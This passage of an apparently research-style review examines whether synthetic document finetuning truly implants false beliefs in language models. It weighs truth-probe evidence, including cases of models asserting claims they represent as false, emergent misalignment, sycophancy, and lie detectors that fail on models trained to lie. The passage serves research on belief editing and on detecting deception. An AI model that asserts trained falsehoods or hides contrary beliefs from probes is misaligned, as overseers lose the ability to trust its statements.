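The framing of a conversation can also move statements along a direction of this kind without any training. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a direction that cleanly separates factual from non-factual answers to science questions. When a prompt sets up an "opposite day" with two examples of reversed answers, the separation shrinks substantially after the first turn and reverses over the next few, so that the non-factual answers score as more factual. The model's weights don't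 change, so a different score doesn't necessarily mean that the model has stored something different. An implanted claim that looks hypothetical in one kind of question might look different in another.

### Probes with a third category

The probes so far have only two categories, so they would force any middle status into "true" or "false". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that a probe needs a third. They write K for the information a model has stored and P(φ | K) for the support that this information gives to a statement φ. With thresholds ζ and ξ, the statement is

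- true if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ
- false if P(not φ | K) ≥ ξ
- neither if both quantities fall below their thresholds

Using a probe with a single direction means assuming that support for a statement and support for its negation always add up to 1. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad reject this assumption. They also point out that a score of 0.5 from an ordinary probe can reflect either the model's uncertainty or the probe's inability to separate the cases. Any implanted claim that scores in the middle is ambiguous in the same way.

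Their own method trains three linear classifiers, one each for true, false and neither, and uses the activations of every token in the statement. It first finds the tokens that best distinguish the category. It then keeps only informative tokens from the part of the statement that settles its truth, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", and trains a second classifier on those. If z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the rescaled outputs of the three classifiers, the probability of category k is

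pₖ = e^zₖ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂ + e^z₃)

A final calibration step produces a set of labels that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. The classification is confident if the set has one label and uncertain if it has several.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this on 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. The "neither" statements had invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Two-category probes often classified these statements confidently as true or false, even with a calibration step that allowed them to abstain. The three-category probe did much better. Its directions for truth and falsehood were not opposites, and pushing activations along its truth direction changed the models' output more than pushing them along the mass-mean direction did (standardised effects of 0.44 and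 0.16).

This makes a middle status for implanted claims more credible, because models evidently represent something besides true and false. Standard probes may therefore misclassify implanted claims by forcing them into one of two categories, but that would not easily explain joint reversal. If the model represented neither temperature as clearly true or false, a forced choice should not favour 450°F so consistently.

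Under the definition above, a statement could also be "neither" either because the model has no information about it or because its information conflicts. A model has no support for any claim about Staakess. It has a great deal of support for 350°F from pretraining and a great deal for 450°F from 40,000 documents, and the two might cancel out. A probe trained only on invented names may learn to detect unfamiliarity, and an implanted claim is certainly familiar to the model. The probe could therefore fail to place the cake claim in its third category even if the support for the two temperatures did cancel out.

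Even the model's lack of information about these names is an assumption. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses names generated in a similar way, acknowledges that nobody can guarantee the names are absent from the training data. It therefore treats the statements only as deliberately unfamiliar.

Fiction may be a better comparison for implanted claims. A model has seen plenty of text about Bikini Bottom, the undersea city in a children's cartoon, and that text is detailed and consistent, much like a set of synthetic documents. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, separated fictional statements from statements with invented names in 21 models. They trained a probe to distinguish true statements from everything else, then retrained it with one of the other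 groups relabelled as true. Their measure of instability was

retraction rate = (true statements that lose the label "true") / (true statements that had it before)

They also ran a version with prompts, showing the model 100 statements from the relabelled group before it judged a real one. Invented names generally caused more retractions than fiction, and the rate with prompts often exceeded 50%. So models treat different kinds of statements without a real-world truth value differently, and familiar ones disrupt their other judgements less. Fictional statements could cause less disruption because their activations resemble those of facts, or because they form a separate group that a probe can relabel without affecting the rest. Applying a probe with separate categories for fiction and unfamiliar statements to models before and after SDF would test much more directly whether implanted claims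 are neither plainly true nor plainly false.

### Training leaves traces that are not disbelief

Even if a probe can reliably distinguish implanted claims from genuine knowledge, that would not show that the model doubts the implanted claims. A person may remember reading one fact yesterday and another in childhood, and believe both equally.

Language models apparently keep something like that record. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on six datasets in sequence. The datasets contained questions and answers about famous people whose names the researchers had replaced with random strings, so the model could not connect them to anything from pretraining. The researchers then averaged the model's activations for each dataset. In a suitable two-dimensional projection, the six averages lay almost on a straight line, in the order of training.

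A linear probe could distinguish people in the first dataset from people in the last with about 90% accuracy, even for people not in the probe's training data. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was about 85% when fine-tuning changed only a small set of added weights, as SDF does. The researchers then trained the small model for 30 more passes on all six datasets mixed together, which did not reward preserving the order. Probe accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Differences in confidence or activation size did not explain the result.

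The model had no basis for treating any of these datasets as less true than the others. The probe was detecting recency, and a probe that compares implanted claims with pretraining knowledge could do the same. The adversarial test controls for this by including implanted true claims, which the model learned at the same stage as the false ones. But the control applies only to the comparison between true and false implants. Both kinds may still differ from pretraining knowledge because they are recent.

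Fine-tuning also leaves a trace of its subject matter in a model's activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran models from before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 samples of text unrelated to the fine-tuning. They averaged the difference between the two versions' activations at each of the first five tokens, then converted these averages into words. For a small Gemma model trained on the cake documents, the most probable word was "Culinary". They tested 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of them made with SDF. An automated investigator with access to the activation differences identified the general subject of the training 91% of the time, compared with 39% for the best investigator that could only chat with the models.

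Minder and colleagues attribute these traces to overfitting. When every training document concerns one subject, a model can improve its predictions by always favouring that subject. Mixing in ordinary web text removed most of the effect, though it also weakened the implanted belief in one small Llama model. The model in the adversarial test had no web text in its training mixture, which could have left strong traces, but its documents covered 40 subjects, so no single subject would have dominated.

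One of Slocum and colleagues' tests suggests that such traces do not mark the claim as true or false. The researchers told fine-tuned models that their recent training had included some false information and asked what it was. In a second version, they said that the information was true. The models sometimes mentioned the implanted claim, about equally often in both versions. The training had made the models more likely to bring up the subject, but they did not associate it with falsehood in particular.

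A more capable model could in principle notice that a claim is recent, unusually prominent and typical of synthetic documents, and infer that someone had implanted it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise the possibility that a model that discovered one implanted claim could find others by looking for claims learned at about the same time. There is little evidence so far that models do this. Before implanting the claims, Slocum and colleagues trained models on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining SDF. In another test, they put the post in the system prompt. Neither made the models less likely to assert the implanted claims.

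### Passing the test without replacing any knowledge

Conversely, a claim that the adversarial probe classifies as true has not necessarily replaced genuine knowledge and become like it. For the after-cutoff claims, the model learned no contrary fact in pretraining that a probe could recover. In the main 70B experiments, the unmodified model declined to answer about half of the open-ended questions about such events because they fell after its knowledge cutoff. After SDF, it declined about 20%. In Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's terms, these claims started out as "neither", and the training filled a gap in the model's knowledge.

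The surprise explanation predicts the same result. The false version of these events is often less surprising than the true one, so a probe that gives lower scores to surprising answers would tend to classify it as true.

Slocum and colleagues list five after-cutoff claims for their main experiments. Two are clearly false: that the Syrian government crushed the uprising, and that Donald Trump abandoned the tariffs of April 2025 before they took effect. The other three appear to describe real events, at least in outline. They concern attacks on Minnesota state lawmakers in June 2025, the detention of Istanbul's mayor in March 2025, and an announcement by physicists at Aalto University of a new quantum theory of gravity. The list may give the real events by mistake, in place of the false versions used in training. But if the models did train on these descriptions, a probe that labelled them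 true was largely correct, and those results provide no evidence about implanted falsehoods.

That leaves the three before-cutoff claims as the best evidence that SDF can make a falsehood indistinguishable from genuine knowledge. The model probably had more knowledge contradicting some of these claims than others. One concerns the Kansas vote on abortion rights, which was national news in the United States. Another claim is that the last speaker of Jedek, a language of Peninsular Malaysia, died in 2022. Far fewer documents must have mentioned Jedek, and a model with 8 billion parameters may have known almost nothing about it. Checking which of these questions the unmodified 8B model answered correctly would show which claims replaced existing knowledge and which only filled a gap.

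## The view that a model can assert a claim it still represents as false

Training could also change a model's answer about the cake without changing which temperature its activations represent as true. Researchers who defend this possibility accept that SDF can flip a standard truth probe. They argue that the outcome depends on the training method, and that some methods teach the model only to assert the claim. Most of their evidence comes from models trained on questions and answers rather than documents.

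### One false claim, two sets of answers

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues started with 20 candidate facts and kept the 12 that an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, already represented as true. For each candidate, they measured how often a truth probe scored a true statement above a false one. The 12 facts they kept scored at least 0.75. The other eight, all about events after the model's training cutoff, scored 0.4 or less. The study therefore leaves out cases like the after-cutoff claims that Slocum and colleagues used, where the model has no earlier belief that could survive.

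One of the 12 false claims is that Remain won Britain's 2016 EU referendum by 52% to 48%. The researchers wrote 120 questions that do not presuppose either result, such as whether a phone plan with EU roaming works on a trip from London to Paris. They had the model answer them under the two kinds of instruction described earlier.

For the instructed-false dataset, the researchers told the model that it answers questions on this subject incorrectly. For the immersive-false dataset, they described a Britain that had stayed in the EU and told the model that it knew this to be true.

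Before training, they deleted both prompts and used a second model, Claude Sonnet 5, to discard any answer that gave the true result or hinted at it through irony or hedging.

### Measuring surviving belief

All the fine-tuned models state the false claim, so the researchers compared them by the gap between the probe's average scores for true and false statements. To make this gap comparable across facts, they divided it by the spread of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts. They call the result the surviving belief in the true fact:

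surviving belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) / (standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts)

A large positive value means that the true version still scores well above the implanted one. A negative value means that the implanted version now scores higher. The same formula, applied to the model before training, gives its prior belief. Here is an invented example for the referendum:

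| Model (all numbers invented) | Mean score, "Leave won" | Mean score, "Remain won" | Standard deviation | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| After instructed-false training | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| After immersive-false training | 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 | −0.6 |

The two models rank the two results in opposite orders, but the implanted belief rate would be zero after either kind of training because both results score above zero.

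The formula also removes the effect of the uniform change from s to ks + c, because the subtraction cancels c and the division cancels k. But if training makes true and false statements harder to separate in general, without reducing the spread of scores on unrelated prompts, the margin shrinks even though nothing specific to the referendum has changed.

### What the margins predicted

After instructed-false training, the margins varied widely between facts, whereas immersive-false training pushed most of them below zero. Two models could therefore state the same falsehood equally fluently while the probe ranked the true and false versions differently in each model.

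To see whether the probe margin predicts anything else about a model, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested it against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated ones. They used two sets of questions unrelated to the implanted facts. One came from the research that first described emergent misalignment, and the other was based on work at the UK AI Security Institute.

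Models with more surviving belief gave more misaligned answers. Across the facts, the correlation was 0.96 on the first set of questions and 0.77 on the second. The exception was a false claim about Pluto, which made its model more misaligned than the margin predicted. When the researchers later compare the two kinds of training, they again report 0.96 for the instructed-false models and say they left Pluto out. The fit across all the facts is therefore looser than 0.96 suggests. With only 12 facts, the estimate is also imprecise, and a 95% interval around 0.77 runs from roughly 0.35 to 0.93.

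Even so, the correlation is evidence that the probe detects something real, because margins that were just noise should not predict how a model answers questions about unrelated subjects. The researchers suggest that the misalignment comes from an internal inconsistency, in which the model asserts something it does not fully believe.

Comparing the two datasets for the same fact gives further support, because it holds the strength of the original belief constant. Immersive-false training produced less misalignment than instructed-false training for all 12 facts on the first set of questions and for 11 on the second, where there was no difference for a claim about mitochondria.

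However, surviving belief does not account for the whole difference, because the instructed-false models were more misaligned even at equal margins. The answers they trained on must have had some other effect, possibly through their tone. The researchers took directions in the model's activations that correspond to character traits and measured how strongly each dataset expressed them. Of eight traits, only sycophancy was reliably stronger in the instructed-false answers for all seven facts examined. A model told to assert something and never qualify it may write in a compliant way, and a model trained on those answers may learn to do the same.

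Sycophancy could also affect the probe. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes several kinds of truth that models represent along partly separate directions. Its experiments include sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to match the user's belief. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, moves the model's representation of these lies further from those of the other kinds. A probe fitted to plain facts may therefore be less informative about a claim the model makes to comply.

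### Answers that are wrong by degrees

In another experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on wrong answers to questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, instead of on a single false claim. For each question, they had a model write a wrong answer and then make it worse three times. Another model rated how wrong each answer was, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. When asked where to see the Eiffel Tower, a model at the mildest level answered Madrid, while one at the most severe level said the tower was floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

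The model became more misaligned as the training answers got worse. In arithmetic, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most severe.

The researchers then compared three measurements on questions kept out of training. In free responses, the models gave answers about as wrong as those they had trained on. In a multiple-choice test with the true answer and one wrong answer from each level, the models still gave the true answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. As the training became more severe, the truth probe became worse at telling wrong answers of that level from true ones.

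The two measures used to look behind the model's stated answers gave conflicting results. The multiple-choice result supports the idea that the model had only learned to assert the wrong answers, since the habit did not carry over to a format not used in training. The probe result suggests that the model's internal representations of the wrong answers had also become more like those of true ones.

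That second reading is hard to accept because the test questions were new, so the models had not been trained to believe those particular wrong answers. It seems more likely that the training changed something general, such as how the models represent an answer they are inclined to give, and that the probe detected this change. But the same concern then applies to the 12 facts, where the probe is the main evidence that the true belief survives.

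The correlation across those facts may also have another explanation. In the experiment, the more strongly the unmodified model disbelieved the training answers, the more misaligned it later became. A firmly held fact might therefore leave a larger surviving belief and also cause more misalignment, without either effect causing the other. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary the surviving belief while holding the fact and the wording of the data constant.

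### A trace of wrong training is not knowledge of the truth

A probe can also detect that a model was trained on wrong answers without detecting any knowledge of the right ones. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers and the other on plausible incorrect ones. Zolfaghari then tested whether a linear probe could identify which version a set of activations came from.

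In four of the five models, the probe did this perfectly within the first three layers. In the fifth it was nearly perfect at a later layer. For most models the probe also worked on exam questions from a different dataset.

Two further tests weaken this result considerably. Zolfaghari trained another pair of models on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could also tell these models apart almost perfectly. Fine-tuning evidently leaves a detectable trace whatever its content. The direction of this trace overlapped little with the direction separating correct from incorrect training, though removing it still made the probe somewhat less confident. When Zolfaghari reworded the questions, the probe's chance of ranking a pair correctly fell to between 52% and 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

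Zolfaghari states that the experiment does not test whether the models still represent the truth. The experiment does show why the design of Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suits that question better. They compare a true and a false statement within one model, so a change that fine-tuning makes equally to all activations cannot create a difference between the two.

### Warnings and pretence

The evidence from SDF does not suggest that a model learns to assert a claim without believing it when the training text says the claim is false. As described earlier, a general warning at the top of each document reduced models' support only for egregious claims. Slocum and colleagues then tried stronger warnings. One summarised the invented story and pointed out which parts were false, and another called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan". They also put warnings into training conversations,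 either in the user's question or in the assistant's reply. None of these reduced the models' support for the more plausible claims.

In the training conversations described earlier, telling the models to pretend kept them from adopting any of the claims, which no other setup did. When Slocum and colleagues put a similar instruction at the top of documents, it blocked egregious claims completely. For the other claims, its clearest effect was on a harder test that shows the model full descriptions of both versions and asks which is more likely.

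This seems to conflict with the instructed-false results, where researchers also told a model to give false answers, but the two cases differ in when the model received the instruction.

| Method | When the model was told the claim is false | States the claim later, without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Warning on documents (Slocum and colleagues) | During training | Yes, though less often for egregious claims |
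| Instruction to pretend, in conversations (Slocum and colleagues) | During training | No |
| Instruction to answer incorrectly (Villegas-Suarez and colleagues) | Only while it wrote the training answers | Yes |

In the pretence experiment, the model could learn to give the false answer only when the prompt was present. The instructed-false data omitted the prompt, so the model had to learn to give that answer in ordinary conversation. Training on pretence therefore does not produce a learned assertion in the sense used here, because the model does not assert the claim without the prompt.

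Slocum and colleagues propose role-playing as the explanation. A simpler one is that the instruction already makes the false answer likely. Training changes weights in response to prediction errors, so an answer that the model already predicts causes little change. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the warning that summarised the invented story must also have made the documents easier to predict, and the models still adopted the plausible claims.

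All these results concern what the models said. Slocum and colleagues did not report truth probes for the models trained on documents with warnings. Those models are good candidates for asserting claims without believing them, since they repeated claims that their training documents marked as false. Their answers alone cannot show whether the warnings preserved the models' internal representation of the true claims.

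### Playing a character

Training a model to speak as a particular person gives a similar test with many more false claims. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to play ten historical figures and five general types from past eras. A model playing Charles Darwin, for example, should accept that a luminiferous aether carries light waves, as physicists of his time did.

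They put truth-probe scores on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true statement scores 1:

calibrated score = (score − mean of false) / (mean of true − mean of false)

If training moved a claim all the way from false to true, its score would rise by 1. After fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, the models adopted the right identity in 98% of tests, but the scores of period beliefs rose by only 0.05 on average.

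The models also gave up these beliefs easily. The researchers had a model state a period belief, then told it that many experts disagreed and asked whether it was sure. They also asked questions whose answers depended on the belief. The table compares three kinds of fine-tuning:

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Change in probe score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
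| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Data that cause emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training, a longer procedure, trains the model on a written account of the character's outlook and then on the model's in-character descriptions of itself. It made the models much more committed to the period beliefs and lowered the probe's scores for modern truths that the character would have rejected. Training only on in-character answers did not lower those scores, and a model trained this way often took back a false claim while still speaking as the character.

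This is some of the best evidence for assertion without belief, because the probe and the behavioural tests support the same conclusion. Their results also partly match for individual claims. Models defended about 7% of claims with probe scores one standard deviation below average, and 27% of those one standard deviation above. However, the comparison with implanted claims is imperfect because Sturgeon and colleagues kept the system prompt describing the character in place during testing, so the models still had an explicit reason to say what the character would say.

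The last row seems to conflict with the findings on surviving belief. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found the most misalignment where the model still represented the true fact, but Sturgeon and colleagues found that misaligned models had moved furthest towards representing falsehoods as true.

But the two groups measured different statements. Sturgeon and colleagues made models misaligned by training them on bad medical advice, then measured the probe's response to other falsehoods. The increase of 0.28 is for statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured the claim they had trained the model to assert. A model might keep its original belief about the trained claim and still change how it represents harmful claims about history. Measuring both kinds of statement in the same models would show whether this happens.

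### Changing the answer without changing what the model represents

A model can learn to assert a claim it still represents as false only if training can change its answers while leaving its representation of the facts mostly intact. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested whether ordinary post-training does this by comparing six base models, which had only been pretrained, with their post-trained versions.

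One test used negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In every model, a linear probe could tell true negated statements from false ones almost perfectly. Several base models still answered poorly when asked whether the statements were true, although they already contained this information. Post-training corrected their answers.

Laubrock copied activations between the base and post-trained versions of four models to find where the correction took place. From the middle layers on, the correction came from the tokens after the statement, where the model was preparing its answer. In earlier layers, the tokens of the statement also contributed, strongly in one model. Post-training had therefore mostly changed how the models used their representation of the statement.

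Here training moved the answers towards the truth. It can also move them away. Laubrock asked the same models whether German texts were written by people or by AI. Probes could separate the two kinds of text well, but post-training made the models' own answers less accurate on average. The measure was

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

where AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen AI text as more AI-like than a human one, and z converts that chance into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A value of zero is guessing. On textbook summaries, the d′ of one model, Gemma 3 12B, fell from 1.64 to 0.68. That corresponds to ranking about 68% of pairs correctly instead of 88%. Meanwhile, a probe trained on the activations of the texts in a base model generally worked almost as well in the post-trained version.

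A little training was enough to change the model's answers. Laubrock fine-tuned the base model OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 news texts correctly labelled as written by people or AI. The labelled texts improved the model's answers about newspaper articles and textbook summaries. They made its answers about short chat messages worse, and it tended to rate human messages as more AI-like than AI messages. The results of probes on the texts themselves changed little.

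These experiments make learned assertion more plausible as a mechanism, but they don't involve implanted claims. The model can work out whether a person wrote a text from the text itself, but it has to recall the usual temperature for baking a cake from memory. The representation also changed. At the last token of the prompt, where the answer forms, probes trained on one version often worked much less well on the other. A probe that finds the right answer in a base model shows only that the information is there. The base model failed to use that information, so it is hard to justify calling it a belief.

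### Which training leaves the old belief in place

The clearest cases of a model asserting a claim without believing it come from training on answers produced by telling a model to say something false or to speak as someone else. Such training teaches the model to state the claim but does little to change what it represents as true. Training on answers that describe a coherent world has a different effect, even when the questions are the same. For example, answers based on one description of a Britain inside the EU agree with one another about trade, travel and politics, so changing one underlying representation may be an easier way to fit them than learning each answer separately. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their lower margins, though they did not test which feature of the immersive answers was responsible.

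SDF also starts from a detailed description of a world, so on this account it should usually leave little surviving belief. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test SDF, and their training data differed from SDF's in source as well as format. They trained on answers that the model itself had written, while SDF uses documents written by another model. Slocum and colleagues found that training on invented conversations worked about as well as training on documents if the model learned to predict both the user's and the assistant's messages. The claims took hold less well when it learned to predict only the assistant's replies, which is the usual practice. The conversational format may therefore account for some of the surviving belief that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured.

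SDF is most likely to produce assertion without belief when the implanted claim is egregious. Models trained on such claims often give the implanted answer, but the standard probe does not reliably label that answer true and the reference answer false. The reference claim could still score well above the implanted one, or the two could now score about the same. The implanted belief rate cannot distinguish these cases, but measuring surviving belief in the cake and gravity models would show how much belief in the reference claim remains.

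## The view that a probe reading does not establish a belief

The evidence about surviving and replaced beliefs comes largely from truth probes, so it depends on the assumption that a probe's output reflects what the model believes. Sceptics accept that a probe can sort true statements from false ones using activations alone, but they argue that its output for an implanted claim could equally reflect what the conversation supports, which answer the model is about to give, or some other property that normally correlates with truth.

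### A system prompt also flips the standard probe

Slocum and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this objection. They ran their standard probe on models that had received the false claim only in a system prompt, without any change to their weights. The result was much the same as after SDF. The probe labelled the implanted answer true and the reference answer false for most claims, but not for the most egregious ones.

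However, the prompted models often abandoned the claims when a second model argued against them. They also gave the implanted answer much less often when Slocum and colleagues told them to scrutinise what they had been taught, while SDF models changed their answers only slightly. Slocum and colleagues conclude that prompting had not changed the models' underlying beliefs. If so, the standard probe gave false positives for the prompted models, and the same result after SDF is weak evidence of belief on its own.

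One possible reply is that a prompted model does believe the claim, but only briefly. A person might sincerely believe a stranger who says that bakers use 450°F, then drop the idea when another stranger calls it nonsense. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) allows for short-lived beliefs of this kind, though it tentatively suggests that some of a model's beliefs should survive new information within a conversation. Even if the prompted models did briefly believe the claims, the standard probe failed to distinguish a claim that a model drops when challenged from one that it defends.

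With the same instruction in place, the probe does separate the two methods, as mentioned earlier:

| How the model received the claim | Standard probe | Standard probe, with instruction | Answers, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Passes for most claims | Larger fall | Large fall |
| SDF | Passes for most claims | Smaller fall | Slight fall |

This is some evidence that SDF implants claims more deeply than prompting does, but the probe may add little. Its output fell most in the models whose answers had changed most, as it would if it only tracked the answers. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because in a prompted model the claim and the instruction to doubt it are both text in the context, and the instruction can cancel the claim. After SDF, the claim is in the weights, where a learned assertion could survive the instruction as easily as a belief could.

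Probes respond to context, which may explain why prompting can flip their readings. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) gave models answers to school science questions, with or without a relevant premise first. For example, the premise that New York is in the northern hemisphere came before an answer about when the city has its shortest period of daylight. In Llama 2 7B, a logistic regression probe trained without premises assigned an average probability of 0.50 to answers without a premise. The average rose to 0.78 after supporting premises and fell to 0.24 after contradicting ones.

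A measure of truth in context should behave this way, but premises made of random characters moved the same probe about as much as the real ones did, and unrelated premises had about 90% of the effect. Training a probe with the premises present roughly halved this interference. Schouten and colleagues also compared versions of OLMo with and without instruction tuning. Their results suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own assessment.

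A system prompt about cakes is an earlier assertion, and Llama 3.3 70B is instruction-tuned, so the standard probe could flip simply because the context supports 450°F. Sceptics need another explanation for the SDF result, because the context there contains no documents about cakes.

### Properties that coincide with truth

The same two philosophers, Levinstein and Herrmann, raised a more general problem in an earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). A supervised probe learns to predict labels, and researchers can label only statements whose truth is well settled. Among such statements, truth coincides almost perfectly with being commonly believed, being easy to verify online, or being accepted by scientists, so a probe that detected any of these properties instead of truth would score just as well.

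SDF can separate these properties from one another. Levinstein and Herrmann's list includes "true or asserted in textbooks", and SDF pipelines generate textbooks among other documents. A probe that detected this property would label 450°F true once the model had learned that textbooks recommend it. The model could learn this without representing the recommendation as correct.

Levinstein and Herrmann tested two early kinds of probe on LLaMA 30B. At the last layer, their version of Azaria and Mitchell's probe classified 83% of scientific statements correctly, but only 41% of negated ones, which is worse than guessing. After they added more training data, including the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies, accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose only to 53%.

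The unsupervised method of Burns and colleagues did no better. Its accuracy was between 50% and 57%, although it met its training objective well. It had learned to detect negation. At the last layer, it gave statements without a negation an average probability of 0.97 and statements with one 0.04, whether or not they were true.

Researchers have since built probes that handle negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann's other objection applies to accurate probes too. They imagine someone who forecasts stock prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong, then predicting the opposite of what he says. These forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are not his beliefs, since he buys shares according to his own forecasts.

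An adversarial probe's training data label implanted claims by their real truth value, so the probe can learn any rule that recovers the truth, including one that reverses the model's own assessment. If such a probe classifies the 450°F claim as false, the activations contain enough information to work that out, but the model may not use that information. The same caution applies when a probe reading suggests that a belief has survived by a large margin, so this objection doesn't favour any one account of what SDF does.

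A probe can also miss a belief that the model has. *Did you lie* describes 13 reasoning models trained to lie, whose written reasoning gives evidence that they believe the opposite of what they say. Detectors generally worked better on more capable models when the models were prompted to lie, but every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on models trained to lie. A lie detector is not quite the same as a truth probe, but an implanted claim is also a trained falsehood, so a probe that labels it true could be missing a contrary belief in the same way.

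### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein's later paper proposes conditions that a representation should meet before anyone calls it a belief. All four are matters of degree. The last column applies them to the cake claim:

| Condition | What it requires | Test for the cake claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The probe's readings are mostly correct on questions the model should be able to answer | The probe still classifies ordinary facts correctly after fine-tuning |
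| Coherence | The readings respect logic and do not depend on wording | If "bakers use 450°F" reads as true, its negation reads as false |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading activations works across subjects | A direction found with companies and plants also works for baking |
| Use | The model relies on the representation to produce its output | Pushing 450°F towards "false" changes the recipes the model writes |

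Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy only on simple, settled questions, so the requirement can be met even when the belief being studied is false. They take the idea from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that we can interpret speakers of an unknown language only by assuming that most of their beliefs are true. An interpreter starts with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, and can identify the speakers' mistakes later. Similarly, Slocum and colleagues checked their probe on ordinary true and false statements before relying on it for implanted claims.

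Herrmann and Levinstein also considered requiring a model's beliefs to be reasonable instead of true. Whoever controls a model's training data can deceive it as thoroughly as Descartes's imagined demon, and the model's false beliefs might then be reasonable. They rejected this version because reasonableness is hard to test, but noted that it might suit models trained on synthetic data, as SDF models are. They quoted the philosopher David Lewis, who thought we should attribute to others the errors we would have made with their evidence and training. By that standard, a model that has read 40,000 documents saying that the Jedek language is extinct, and almost nothing to the contrary, probably ought to believe it. Believing the inverse cube law is harder to defend, because the model's evidence also includes everything it read about physics in pretraining.

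Coherence puts a different light on cases where the probe labels both temperatures true. For Herrmann and Levinstein, endorsing two incompatible claims would be a reason to doubt that the probe had found a belief at all. They ask for something close to the rules of probability:

P(A) + P(not A) = 1

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

If a probe assigns "bakers use 450°F" a probability of 0.88 (an invented number), it should assign the negation about 0.12 and "bakers use 450°F and Paris is in France" no more than 0.88. Slocum and colleagues report results for multiple-choice answers and short chats, which do not show whether readings for implanted claims follow these rules. Even for ordinary facts, readings were only moderately coherent in the tests described earlier.

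### Whether one direction works everywhere

Uniformity matters because researchers usually find the truth direction with one kind of text and apply it to another. Slocum and colleagues, for example, trained a probe on DBpedia14 items and applied it to statements about gravity, golf and Syria. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, a model's activations contain truth directions that work across many subjects and others that work in only one. Probes trained on a single kind of truth often transferred poorly to another, while a probe trained on all of them together did well. The angle between two probes, adjusted for how activations vary, closely predicted how well one would work on the other's data (R² = 0.98).

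The wording around a statement can affect a probe as much as the statement's subject does. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained two sets of probes on Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Slocum and colleagues used for their adversarial test. They trained one set on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and the other on the same statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the directions that the two sets learned were almost orthogonal.

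Orthogonal probes can still agree in practice. If two entries of an activation always rise together, a probe that uses only the first will give the same labels as one that uses only the second. But when Poulis and colleagues applied probes trained on plain statements after a question asking the model to judge the statement, performance on simple facts dropped sharply at some layers. With the question, however, probes trained on arithmetic transferred better to facts about cities. Several different instructions produced very similar directions, so the largest difference was between asking the model to judge a statement and only showing it one.

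Poulis and colleagues also found a reversal unrelated to belief. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities misclassified almost every negated statement. Joint reversal of an implanted and a reference claim is therefore less decisive than it may seem, because wording can also reverse a probe's labels. The problem disappeared in the middle layers, where the part of the signal that does not depend on negation became stronger than the part that does. At layer 12 the two parts were still about equally strong. Slocum and colleagues placed their adversarial probe at layer 15, probably late enough to avoid most of this effect, though the layers may behave differently for multiple-choice answers.

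Even at later layers, the probes failed when a model had to keep track of intermediate results. A probe trained on statements of the form "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France" did well with lists of two cities. With lists of five, it had only a 57% chance of scoring a true statement above a false one, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 82%. Such failures limit what a probe can show about the remote consequences of an implanted claim. If a probe gives the wrong reading for a statement about how quickly bakery ovens wear out, the cause may be the number of steps the inference requires rather than what the model believes.

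A probe's accuracy can also depend on the format of a conversation. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) reports that probes trained on plain statements worked quite well on short conversations that ended in a lie. Its results on other formats, including ones where the lie came earlier, suggest that broad generalisation is harder.

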